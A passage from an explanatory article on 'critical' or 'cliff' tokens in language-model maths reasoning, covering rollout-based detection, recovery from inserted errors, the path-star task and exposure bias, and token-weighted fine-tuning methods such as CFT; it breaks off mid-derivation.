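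In 32 of the GSM8K solutions and 31 of the MATH ones, the critical token came after the error, so the model could still have recovered for a while after its mistake. More surprisingly, the critical token came before any error in 33 and 56 cases. In one word problem described by Lin and colleagues, the model wrote "owed", and no rollout from there reached the right answer, but many did when "owed" was replaced with "paid". The word presumably committed the model to a misreading that only became an error later. Numbers were the largest group of critical tokens in GSM8K (32 of 100) and operators in MATH (31), but ordinary words and punctuation together made up 55 and 44, so a method limited to numbers and operators would miss about half.

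The team then made the model choose a different token in place of the critical one. With this change, about 30% of single attempts reached the right answer (pass@1), and for over 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts did (pass@64). A success probability of 3.5% per attempt is enough for a 90% chance of at least one success in 64, so the pass@64 figure is less impressive than it sounds. The pass@1 figure is a real improvement, although the baseline is zero by definition.

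Ko and colleagues ran a broader study. They tested seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, on 230 problems from three benchmarks: GSM1K, which resembles GSM8K; the MATH500 subset of MATH; and the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained at least one cliff token. In one of these, the cliff token was itself the error. When factorizing 1,092, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3, so it added up the distinct prime factors to 22 instead of 25.

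To check whether cliffs cause failures, they sampled new continuations of the wrong solutions from just before and just after the first cliff token in each. Across 21 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 averaged 0.60 without the cliff token and 0.23 with it. The new samples matter because a search through thousands of noisy estimates for large drops will find some that are only chance, so the rollouts used to pick out a token can't give a fair measure of the damage it did.

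Sampling from before the first cliff also produced more correct answers than sampling from before Lin's critical token in 18 of 19 comparable combinations of model and benchmark. We would expect this if the chance of a correct answer drops early, at the first cliff, and disappears at the critical token.

### Hard cases

The definitions can disagree when a model makes a mistake and later repairs it. In one AIME solution, Qwen3-4B's success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Then the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the probability recovered to 0.80. The mistake was a miscalculated value, 443, and neither cliff token was part of it. A human marker would report one error, and Ko and colleagues report two cliffs, but the solution has no critical token because it ended correctly. Of the solutions with a cliff token,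 32.4% still reached the right answer.

The opposite case is a valid step that suits the model badly, like "Expand" in the example. One of Phi-4's training pairs came from an equation with fractions, which the model could solve by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are correct, but the model finished more reliably after cross-multiplying. A grader who checks whether each step is true would accept either one. Training on such a token may well be useful, because it steers the model towards methods it can carry out, but it doesn't correct an error.

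If a model can't solve a problem at all, no token in its answer is decisive. Llama-3.2-1B got 30 AIME problems wrong without a single cliff, because its success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout. Lin's definition would wrongly mark the first token of such a solution, and Ruan's can't be applied without a correct solution. Phi-4's developers kept only questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8. All these methods therefore find errors in problems the model can sometimes solve, and are of little help when it lacks the necessary knowledge.

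The most awkward case is a confident mistake. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.99 whenever it expands this bracket. Its success probability is already low before it writes the plus, so it barely drops at that token. Yet the plus is the error, and replacing it with a minus would save the solution. Swapping the token can therefore reveal the error, even though comparing the success probability before and after the token can't.

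### Why improbable tokens are a poor guide

A little algebra explains the difference. Let p be the probability of the token that the model wrote, S the success probability after it, and S̄ the average success probability over the other tokens it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Before the model chooses, its success probability is pS + (1 − p)S̄. The drop at the token is therefore

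$$S_{t-1} - S_t = (1-p)(\bar S - S)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model would have chosen a different token, and the second measures how much the outcome depended on the choice. For the plus sign in the example, the factors are 0.73 and about 0.84, which multiply to give the drop of 0.61. A rare synonym also has a large first factor, but its second factor is near zero, so a search for improbable tokens mostly finds unusual wording. The cross-entropy loss has the same limitation because the size of its derivative, 1 − p, is only the first factor.

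Low probability also seems to be a poor way to find cliff tokens. Ko and colleagues found that between 38% and 82% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, were the model's first choice, compared with 95% to 97% of all tokens. Checking only the tokens that the model ranked second or lower would therefore find many more cliff tokens than checking the same number at random, but in most of the models it would miss more than half of them.

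Bigelow and colleagues tested the same idea with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, from coin-flip puzzles to storytelling. They found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it marked a sudden change in the answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they included only greedy tokens and left out those the model ranked second, where one might expect the most trouble. In one of their examples, the model settled on the wrong actress when it wrote the name "Mia" in its first step. In another, the result depended on whether it opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

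### Three kinds of cliff, and a problem with one of them

Ko's team sort cliff tokens by the state of the model when it wrote them. At a deterministic cliff, the token was the model's first choice and the token entropy was below 0.056 nats, which implies a probability above 0.99. An uncertain cliff was also the first choice, but with higher entropy. At a sampled-off cliff, the entropy was high and the random draw landed on a token other than the first choice. The mix varies a good deal between models (rows may not add up to 100, because a few cliffs fit none of the types):

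| Model | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Near-certain first choices among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% |
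| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 77.6% |

In both the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, larger models have more deterministic cliffs and fewer sampled-off ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their failures come less from unlucky sampling and more from mistakes they make with near certainty.

This reading conflicts with the formula above. A token with a probability p over 0.99 can't lower the success probability by more than 0.01, because the factor 1 − p is less than 0.01, but a cliff requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18. So the deterministic cliffs can hardly be real drops, and must be mostly chance, or perhaps an artefact of restarting the model in the middle of a text.

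Chance could easily produce that many cliffs. If the true success probability stays at 0.5, two independent sets of 64 rollouts will differ by enough to count as a cliff about three times in a thousand. A solution that hovers around 0.5 for 300 tokens would therefore contain about one false cliff on average. The margin in Ko's threshold makes a false cliff unlikely in any single comparison, but some are likely across thousands of comparisons.

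Two of their own checks also suggest that some cliffs may be estimation errors. In nine correct MATH500 solutions by Qwen3-4B, new rollouts gave a success rate of 0.62 before the first cliff token and 0.61 after it, so the drop had vanished. They also found only 41% of the cliffs when they measured success at every fourth token, and 35% at every 32nd. They attribute the missed cliffs to success rates that fall and recover within a few tokens. But one-off misestimates would also explain why most of the missed cliffs were already missed at every fourth token.

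If false cliffs fall on near-certain tokens about as often as those tokens occur, then roughly 69% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B are false (47.9 divided by 69.1), but only 12% of those in Llama-3.2-1B. Of the remaining cliffs, roughly a quarter to a third fall on the first-choice token in the Llama models, and about half do in the others. Low probability is therefore still an unreliable guide, though a better one than the 82% figure suggests. The trend with size may only reflect larger models having fewer real cliffs, which would raise the share of false ones. The 32.4% of solutions that "recovered" must also include some that had never gone wrong. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 0.60 against 0.23, is unaffected because it comes from new samples.

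### What it costs to find them

Running rollouts from every token takes a lot of compute because each rollout has to complete the rest of the solution. With N rollouts per token, a solution of T tokens requires generating about NT²/2 tokens, so doubling its length quadruples the total. Lin and colleagues generated an average of 581,425 extra tokens per GSM8K answer and 7.6 million per MATH answer. At 64 rollouts per token, those totals correspond to solutions of only about 135 and 490 tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors for their 1,610 solutions. A GSM1K solution took about half an hour of processor time, and an AIME solution took about seven and a half hours.

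Bigelow and colleagues paid about two dollars per GPT-3.5 answer, for roughly a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions per task. Ruan's substitution test needs only one or two greedy continuations per token. But one continuation gives only a yes or no, so a substitute that fails 51% of the time can get the same result as one that always fails.

To avoid rollouts altogether, Lin's team developed a method they call contrastive estimation. They sample 64 solutions to each problem and fine-tune two copies of the model, one on correct solutions and one on common kinds of wrong solution. A token that the second copy finds much more probable than the first is suspicious. With P⁺ and P⁻ for the probabilities from the two copies, the score of a token is

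$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^{+}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta \log P^{-}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z$$

Z makes the scores at each position add up to 1, and the team set β to 1. A low score marks a likely critical token. Suppose the copy trained on correct solutions gives the plus sign a probability of 0.1 and the minus sign 0.9, while the other copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Before normalization, the plus sign scores 0.1²/0.6, or 0.017, and the minus sign scores 0.9²/0.4, or 2.025. After normalization, the plus sign scores 0.008.

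A weakness of the formula, however, is that the score still partly measures low probability. Where the two copies agree completely, the score equals the token's ordinary probability, so an unusual but harmless word to which both assign 0.05 scores 0.05. cDPO, the training method built on these scores, weights each token of a wrong solution by 1 − s_t, so the harmless word gets a weight of 0.95, almost as much as the fatal plus sign's 0.99.

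Lin and colleagues estimate that the method needs 0.002% of the compute that rollouts need for the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Their estimate treats one pass of the model over a whole answer as equal to generating a single token, and it leaves out the 64 solutions sampled per problem. At 135 tokens per solution, those samples alone would bring the share to about 1.5%, which is still a very large saving.

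Another option that takes little compute is to train a small classifier on the results of rollouts. Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reject Only Critical Tokens* to speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them, normally rejecting many that would have done no harm. In one of their examples, the draft model multiplied 127 by 72 and wrote 9,244, and changing the 2 to a 1 corrected the answer. They call a drafted token a pivot if the large model's success rate after it falls below a set fraction of the rate before it. The classifier predicts pivots from the large model's internal state, the token's probability and the entropy.

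With an intermediate setting on GSM8K, the large model (Qwen3-8B) kept 71% of the drafted tokens instead of 45%, and accuracy fell only from 94% to 93.4%. On AIME problems, the same setting reduced accuracy from 73% to 61.6%. The classifier apparently misses too many harmful tokens on hard problems, where solutions are long and a single miss can make the answer wrong.

### How well models recover

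The probability of success after an error includes the chance that the model notices and repairs it. The better a model is at this, the fewer of its errors are decisive. Several recent experiments have tested recovery by inserting errors.

The most encouraging results come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). They tested nine open reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's working at five different points, inserted a faulty step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the model continue from there in eight separate attempts. In most cases, the model still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. Early interruptions did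 more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered worst. A faulty step made the working 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

In another test, one model continued another's disrupted working. QwQ-32B, the strongest model in this test, recovered on 97% of the problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun. The small model recovered on only 65% of the problems it had begun itself and 67% of those QwQ-32B had begun. Whether an error is decisive thus depends far more on which model continues the working than on which model made the error.

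Phrases of doubt such as "Wait" became more frequent right after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, doubt fell to less than half its usual level, and accuracy fell more consistently than it did after any of the inserted errors. Adding "Wait" after a faulty step raised recovery on logic problems by less than one percentage point, but recovery was already so high that it had little room to improve. The small gain is therefore weak evidence on whether doubt causes the repair or merely accompanies it.

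A model can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the working. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, openly corrected the slip in fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78%, they carried it through to a wrong result in the working but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered openly in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases. The hidden recoveries also occurred on newly written problems, so the models weren't just remembering published answers.

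Models without this kind of training seem to do worse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) counted open self-correction in 27% of continuations, separately from silent bypass, where the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the inserted error. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers pointed out where the error was.

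Some experiments of this type accidentally measure whether the model can copy an answer. If the researchers corrupt a step but leave a later line that states the correct answer, the model can copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that, in this situation, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 99%, despite the corrupted reasoning. A fair test has to cut off everything after the error, as von Recum's team did.

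Even a fair test probably overstates how well models deal with their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues also looked at ordinary solutions, with no errors inserted, and found that when the working ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right in at most about one case in nine. This leaves out errors the models had already repaired, but the gap from the 55% to 78% for inserted errors is still large. A model would almost never write a slip like 3 + 4 = 6 itself, so it has a good chance of noticing one that was inserted. Its own mistakes are harder to notice because they come from the same probabilities it would have to use to check them.

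## Why copying correct text may never teach the decisive choice

Averaging the loss over a long answer dilutes the signal from a decisive error, which slows learning, but the model can still learn to avoid the error if it recurs often enough. Copying correct text has another weakness that more repetition may not fix. Under teacher forcing, every prediction in training starts from correct text, so the model never practises continuing after its own mistake and sees no example of someone noticing a mistake and going back.

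This gap is usually called exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the worry to older work on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions. One wrong action takes the program into situations the expert never demonstrated, where further mistakes become more likely. Like the compounding formula, this complaint assumes that the model predicts well as long as the preceding text is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce even such a model, because the correct text before a token may reveal the token.

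### One real choice

Their test case is the path-star task. Several separate paths lead away from a centre node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The model reads the connections in random order, then the centre and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small invented instance has two paths:

> Connections: 15→9, 20→11, 6→3, 8→15, 20→8, 11→6. Start: 20. Goal: 9. Path: 20, 8, 15, 9.

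Only the node after 20 requires a choice, since it could be 8 or 11. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, 9, which follows 15, which follows 8, which follows 20. The model has to do this internally before it writes the 8. After that, it only needs to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy its other end, then do the same with 15.

In training, teacher forcing supplies the correct 8 whatever the model predicted. The model can therefore learn to predict 15 and 9 by following connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his coach's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, the later nodes have almost no loss and so contribute almost no gradient. The model needs the route through those nodes to choose the first node correctly, but they no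 longer train it to find that route. Only the first node remains as a useful target, with no intermediate steps to learn from.

One target, the first node, may be too little to learn from. Suppose a method for finding that node consists of l steps, and the model has |C| candidate operations for each step, such as "find this node in the list and read the token two places before it". There are then |C|^l possible methods. With ten candidates per step, that is 10,000 methods for four steps and 10^19 for 19 steps. If a single wrong step ruins the prediction, an almost correct method scores no better than a completely wrong one, so the learner gets no signal that it is close. Bachmann and Nagarajan's proposition is that learning from the first node alone then takes time at least proportional to |C|^l.

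The proposition assumes discrete operations and this all-or-nothing sensitivity. It also assumes that pretraining gives no useful head start, that there are too many graphs to memorize, and that the paths aren't very short. The path-star task fits these assumptions poorly, because every step backwards is the same operation, and a learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only |C| methods to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede this, and say their arguments are conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof.

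*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. The model memorizes the connections of one fixed graph in its parameters, instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. It trains on complete paths to some of the end nodes and then has to find the paths to the others, which it can do even on massive graphs. The proposed explanation is that the model's internal representations place nodes according to their distance in the whole graph, so it can find the first node without a long chain of lookups. Exponential search is therefore not inevitable, and the difficulty depends heavily on how the model stores the graph.

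### Perfect in training, guessing in the test

For each layout, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 graphs with node numbers drawn from 100 possible values, and tested on new graphs of the same layout. They used a small Transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. They trained until the models got every training example right, for up to 500 passes over the data. (With 20 paths, the models struggled to fit even the training set.) The results for GPT-2 Large, in per cent, were:

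| Paths × nodes per path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Completes a path from a random first node | Teacher removed | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was about 1/d for d paths, the same as picking the first node at random and continuing correctly. The small Transformer and Mamba had similar accuracy. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path almost perfectly, even if it led away from the goal. This resembles the wrong algebra solution, where every step after the mistake is valid. Compounding errors can't explain the failure, because the small Transformer, given the right first node, completed paths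 of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the teacher by replacing the answer's nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, while keeping the real nodes as targets. The model could no longer follow connections from a node it had been given. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the smaller layouts, and in the 5 × 5 case it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. But the small Transformer solved only the 2 × 5 layout, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit even the training data, so removing the shortcut also made the task much harder to learn.

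Reversing the path worked far more reliably. If the answer starts at the goal, each node can be found from the previous one with a single lookup, so no difficult choice remains. The tokens and the loss stay the same and only the order changes, but nearly all the failures disappear. A milder version of the effect appears in three-digit addition, where a small Transformer learned from fewer examples when trained without teacher forcing, and from fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed.

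### Would a larger weight help?

Giving the first node a larger token weight, even ten times larger, would do little to fix the problem. The models had memorized the answers for the training graphs, so they already predicted the first node correctly there, and both the loss on that token and its derivative were close to zero.

Bachmann and Nagarajan in effect tried the extreme version of this remedy. They removed the rest of the path from the target, so the loss depended only on the first node. GPT-2 Large's accuracy still stayed near chance, at 50.2% with two paths of five nodes and 18.9% with five paths. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the test with a smaller Transformer and two million examples. All 44 runs failed, 11 for each number of paths from two to five.

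In both experiments the collection of graphs was fixed, so the models could still memorize. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new examples throughout training, 100 million per run. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. This time the models divided their probability evenly among the possible first nodes, so the loss on the decisive token never approached zero. With five paths it would stay at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while the loss on the later nodes is close to zero. The model still doesn't learn the decisive token, even though that token then accounts for practically the entire loss instead of being diluted by the others.

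This may be because the expected derivative, p_i − q_i, is zero as long as the model can't use the goal to tell the paths apart. Each candidate is then correct in one case out of five, and the model already gives it a probability of one fifth. On any one of these graphs, the derivative on the correct node is large (−0.8), but the derivatives from different graphs cancel, as they do for free wording. A larger weight would scale them all equally, so they would still cancel.

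None of these experiments tried a moderate weight, such as ten on the first node and one elsewhere. Training on the first node alone is an imperfect test because it removes any useful practice the other nodes provide. Still, once the model has learned to follow connections, the other nodes contribute almost nothing, so a moderate weight would have nearly the same effect as training on the first node alone.

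The minus sign in the algebra problem doesn't have this difficulty, because predicting it takes only a short calculation from the text before it. The path-star failure is more relevant to choosing a method at the start of a long proof, where the right choice depends on something that only comes up many lines later.

### What exactly goes wrong

Frydenlund disputes that the shortcut is the real cause. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund kept the connections within each path in order, shuffled only the paths, and put the question before the graph. Ordinary next-token training then succeeded in all 44 runs, although the shortcut was still available. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first node always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the list and the model can find it by counting. The result still shows that learning the shortcut doesn't prevent a model from learning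 the first node when there is an easy way to find it.

Memorization doesn't fully explain the failure either. Showing the standard left-to-right Transformer the same graph with different goals kept it from memorizing when there were three or more paths, but it still guessed when the connections were shuffled. An encoder-only model, which reads text in both directions, learned the task in 43 of 44 runs, but it trained on partly masked answers rather than simply copying from left to right.

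In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund argues that the model lacks easier versions of the problem that would help it learn the full method. One remedy is to let the question name any node on the path, instead of always the last. A node next to the centre reveals the answer directly, the next one out requires one step back, and so on. This made small graphs learnable, again without removing the shortcut. So did mixing graphs of different lengths, hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the input, and training on branching trees before testing on plain paths.

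All these methods break down as the paths become longer or more numerous, and they can be fragile on small graphs too. With a fixed dataset and the other original conditions, varying the node in the question worked in only 3 of 20 runs. In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to list the first node of every path together with its end node before giving the path. This requires no choice between paths. The models could pick out the first nodes and the end nodes but mostly couldn't match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be tracing any path at all through a shuffled list, so "planning" may be the wrong word for what the models lack.

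Frydenlund's results refute the broad claim that next-token training can't teach a standard language model this task. But copying the plain reference answers in order didn't teach these models the first node, and each successful remedy changed what the model read or what it had to predict. How much this matters for real text is unclear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would fail to plan its plot twists, while Frydenlund expects more complex tasks to suffer less. Neither tested this. Mathematical text contains plenty of one-step and two-step problems, which supports Frydenlund's expectation, but an unusual proof may have few easy versions.

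### Predicting further ahead

Several newer training objectives keep the ordinary loss and add a task involving later tokens. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead. At the centre of a path-star graph, these layers have to predict later nodes without seeing the ones in between, so following connections one at a time is no longer enough. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses this on a graph with two paths of three nodes and finds that the model learns to reason backwards from the goal. The same attention patterns appeared in an eight-layer model on five paths of five nodes.

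Predicting exact tokens far ahead is difficult, however. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) instead train the model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. They compared the objectives on four layouts with three or five paths. Ordinary training solved none of them. Multi-token prediction with four future tokens solved three but got only 19.5% on the 5 × 5 layout, while ranking reached 100% on all four. The ordinary model scored 0.1% on the 5 × 5 layout, far below the 20% it would get from the shortcut of guessing the first node and following the connections. It evidently hadn't learned even that shortcut, so on this layout the comparison partly measures how easily each model trains.

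Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Trained on the original 200,000 graphs, the model solved nearly every test problem on layouts of up to seven paths of seven nodes. Three other look-ahead objectives, including multi-token prediction, failed on at least some of the layouts. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, can also solve 5 × 5 graphs, but that some training runs stagnate.

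Teoh and colleagues also tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Models trained the ordinary way solved 33.1% of the puzzles, and models trained with their method solved between 54.8% and 58.7%, depending on how far ahead the method predicted. Most of the false equations came in the last line. The earlier steps had apparently made the target unreachable, and the model wrote an invalid equation to reach it anyway. A human marker would put the error token in the last line, although the decisive choice came earlier.

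The gains on general language tasks are much smaller. Teoh's method raised the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%. In Zuhri's 7-billion-parameter models, which were further trained on mathematics, ranking raised the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 55.6% but lowered the MATH score from 21.7% to 20.4%. If ordinary text regularly caused failures as severe as those on the path-star task, these objectives would probably have helped more.

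### When the common answer is the bad one

Copying can also fail because the training texts usually make the worse choice. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with parity, the product of a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Some of the training answers are long and give every running product, while the others give only the final result. A long answer is easy to learn because each token takes one multiplication, but predicting the product of 50 numbers in a single step is believed to be extremely hard for neural networks.

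A Transformer trained on almost 13 million examples, a quarter of them with long answers, was still right only half the time under greedy decoding. But it had learned the long method. With sampling, it wrote a long, correct answer about 25% of the time and otherwise guessed, so its overall accuracy was about 62.5%.

The decisive token is the second one, where the model either stops or continues. Let p be the share of long answers. A long answer always begins with the first number in the list, and a short one begins with the same value half the time, by chance. Given that first token, the probability that the answer continues is

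$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds one half only if p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so greedy decoding stops and leaves a guess. The threshold in the experiments was also about one third. The model's probabilities already match the training answers, so the expected gradient at this token is zero. Multiplying the loss at this position by ten, whichever token comes next, would leave the best prediction at 0.4.

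Reinforcement learning changes the share of long answers because it depends on whether the answer is right. In STaR, the simplest method the team studied, the model trains on its own correct answers. All the long answers are correct but only half the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises the share of long answers from p = 0.25 to 0.4, which is enough for greedy decoding to switch to the long method. From a share of 1%, the switch would take six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. Their Transformers behaved similarly with GRPO, rising from chance to perfect accuracy after a tiny fraction of the examples used in the first stage.

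They found a related pattern in Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, where only 5% of the fine-tuning examples included the working. During fine-tuning, the model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model that had seen the working every time, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. The model then kept improving, probably by drawing on its pretraining, which the parity theory doesn't cover.

Reinforcement learning can amplify the long method only if the model has already learned it. In the hardest multiplication test, which used seven-digit numbers and showed the working in 10% of the examples, none of the three runs learned the long method from copying, and reinforcement learning failed as well. Similarly, in the path-star task, a reward for a correct path identifies the right first node, which the reference path already did. Reinforcement learning has no better method to amplify unless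 the model sometimes writes out the backward route before it answers.

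## Changing the weight of tokens in supervised fine-tuning

Multiplying the loss at one position can't help where the expected gradient there is zero, as in the path-star and parity tasks. The minus sign in the algebra problem is a more ordinary error. The text before it determines it, and the loss pushes in the right direction on every visit, so one might hope to speed things up by pushing harder. The general form is a loss with a token weight w_t for every position:

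$$L = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1 and Z to the number of tokens. The software normally treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so a weight of 0.5 halves a token's gradient and a weight of 0 removes it. (The token stays in the text from which the model predicts later ones.)

Researchers disagree about which tokens should get the larger weights. Some train only on tokens that decide the answer. Others lower the weight of every token to which the model assigns a low probability, even a correct token whose low probability causes the model to err. Both approaches have outperformed ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

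### Training only on tokens that decide the answer

Ruan and colleagues use weights of 0 and 1 in a method they call critical token fine-tuning (CFT). A token in a correct solution gets a weight of 1 only if it is counterfactually critical, meaning that both substitutes lead to a wrong answer. Z is the number of tokens with weight 1, so the loss is an average over those tokens alone. In the 1,000-token answer from the earlier calculation, giving only the sign a weight of 1 would raise the sign's share of the gradient from 0.54% to 100%.

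They trained five open models on GSM8K and tested them on eleven mathematics benchmarks. The mask kept between 6.7% and 11.6% of the tokens, depending on the model. For comparison, they also tried a mask that kept the same number of tokens but chose those with the highest entropy. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Entropy mask | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
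| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

The gains on the two Qwen2.5 models are large. On Llama-3.1-8B, CFT did worse than SFT on six of the eleven benchmarks, including GSM8K itself. Its average was half a point higher, but only because of an eight-point gain on one set of problems about tables. Each figure is also the best result from several combinations of learning rate and batch size, so a half-point lead is hard to interpret.

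On Qwen2.5-7B, a mask based on entropy and one based on attention (how strongly the model draws on a token when it processes others) each gained 2.6 points over SFT. Part of CFT's 6.4-point gain may therefore come from training on fewer tokens, regardless of which ones. A random mask would be the cleanest control. But the choice of tokens does seem to matter, because the average fell from 59.2% to 57.2% when Ruan's team loosened the criterion so that one failed substitute was enough to select a token.

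Over 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions were numbers. Training that model on all the numbers and no other tokens gave a result between those of SFT and CFT. The same method badly hurt Llama-3.1-8B, for which a quarter of the critical tokens were words.

The main limitation of these experiments is that each model trained only on its own greedy solutions that reached the right answer, so every token in the training data was already the model's first choice. If the model wrongly prefers a plus sign in some equation, its greedy solution comes out wrong and is excluded from the training set. CFT in this form therefore strengthens good choices and can correct bad ones only indirectly, if what the model learns on problems it can solve carries over to problems it can't.

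Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.5% of the GSM8K training problems when it produced its own training data, but only 23.4% of the test problems before fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT raised the test score to 57.2%. The test problems are unlikely to have been so much harder. The prompts probably differed, and the model had to learn the expected form of an answer.

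Ruan's team also extended the method to problems the model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 1,459 training problems with greedy decoding, so the team sampled up to 100 solutions to each until one was right, which worked for 1,334. These solutions can contain tokens the model would not have chosen greedily. To save rollouts, the team marked as critical the 15% of tokens whose probability had risen most between the original model and the CFT-trained one. Adding the new solutions raised CFT's average from 59.2% to 59.9%, while ordinary SFT's average fell by 0.4 points despite a 1.8-point gain on GSM8K. This is the closest the paper comes to testing correction, and the effect is small.

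OLMo2-7B scored 4.7 points lower after SFT on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions than after SFT on its own. Masking Qwen's solutions raised the score by 4.8 points, to about the same level as SFT on OLMo2's own solutions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, CFT scored 49.8% and SFT scored 46.4%.

### Lowering the weight of unlikely tokens

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from a comparison with reinforcement learning. For a question x with reference answer y\*, the SFT gradient is −∇log π(y\*|x). One can write it as a sum over all possible answers in which only the reference counts, then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability:

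$$-\nabla \log \pi(y^{*}\mid x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

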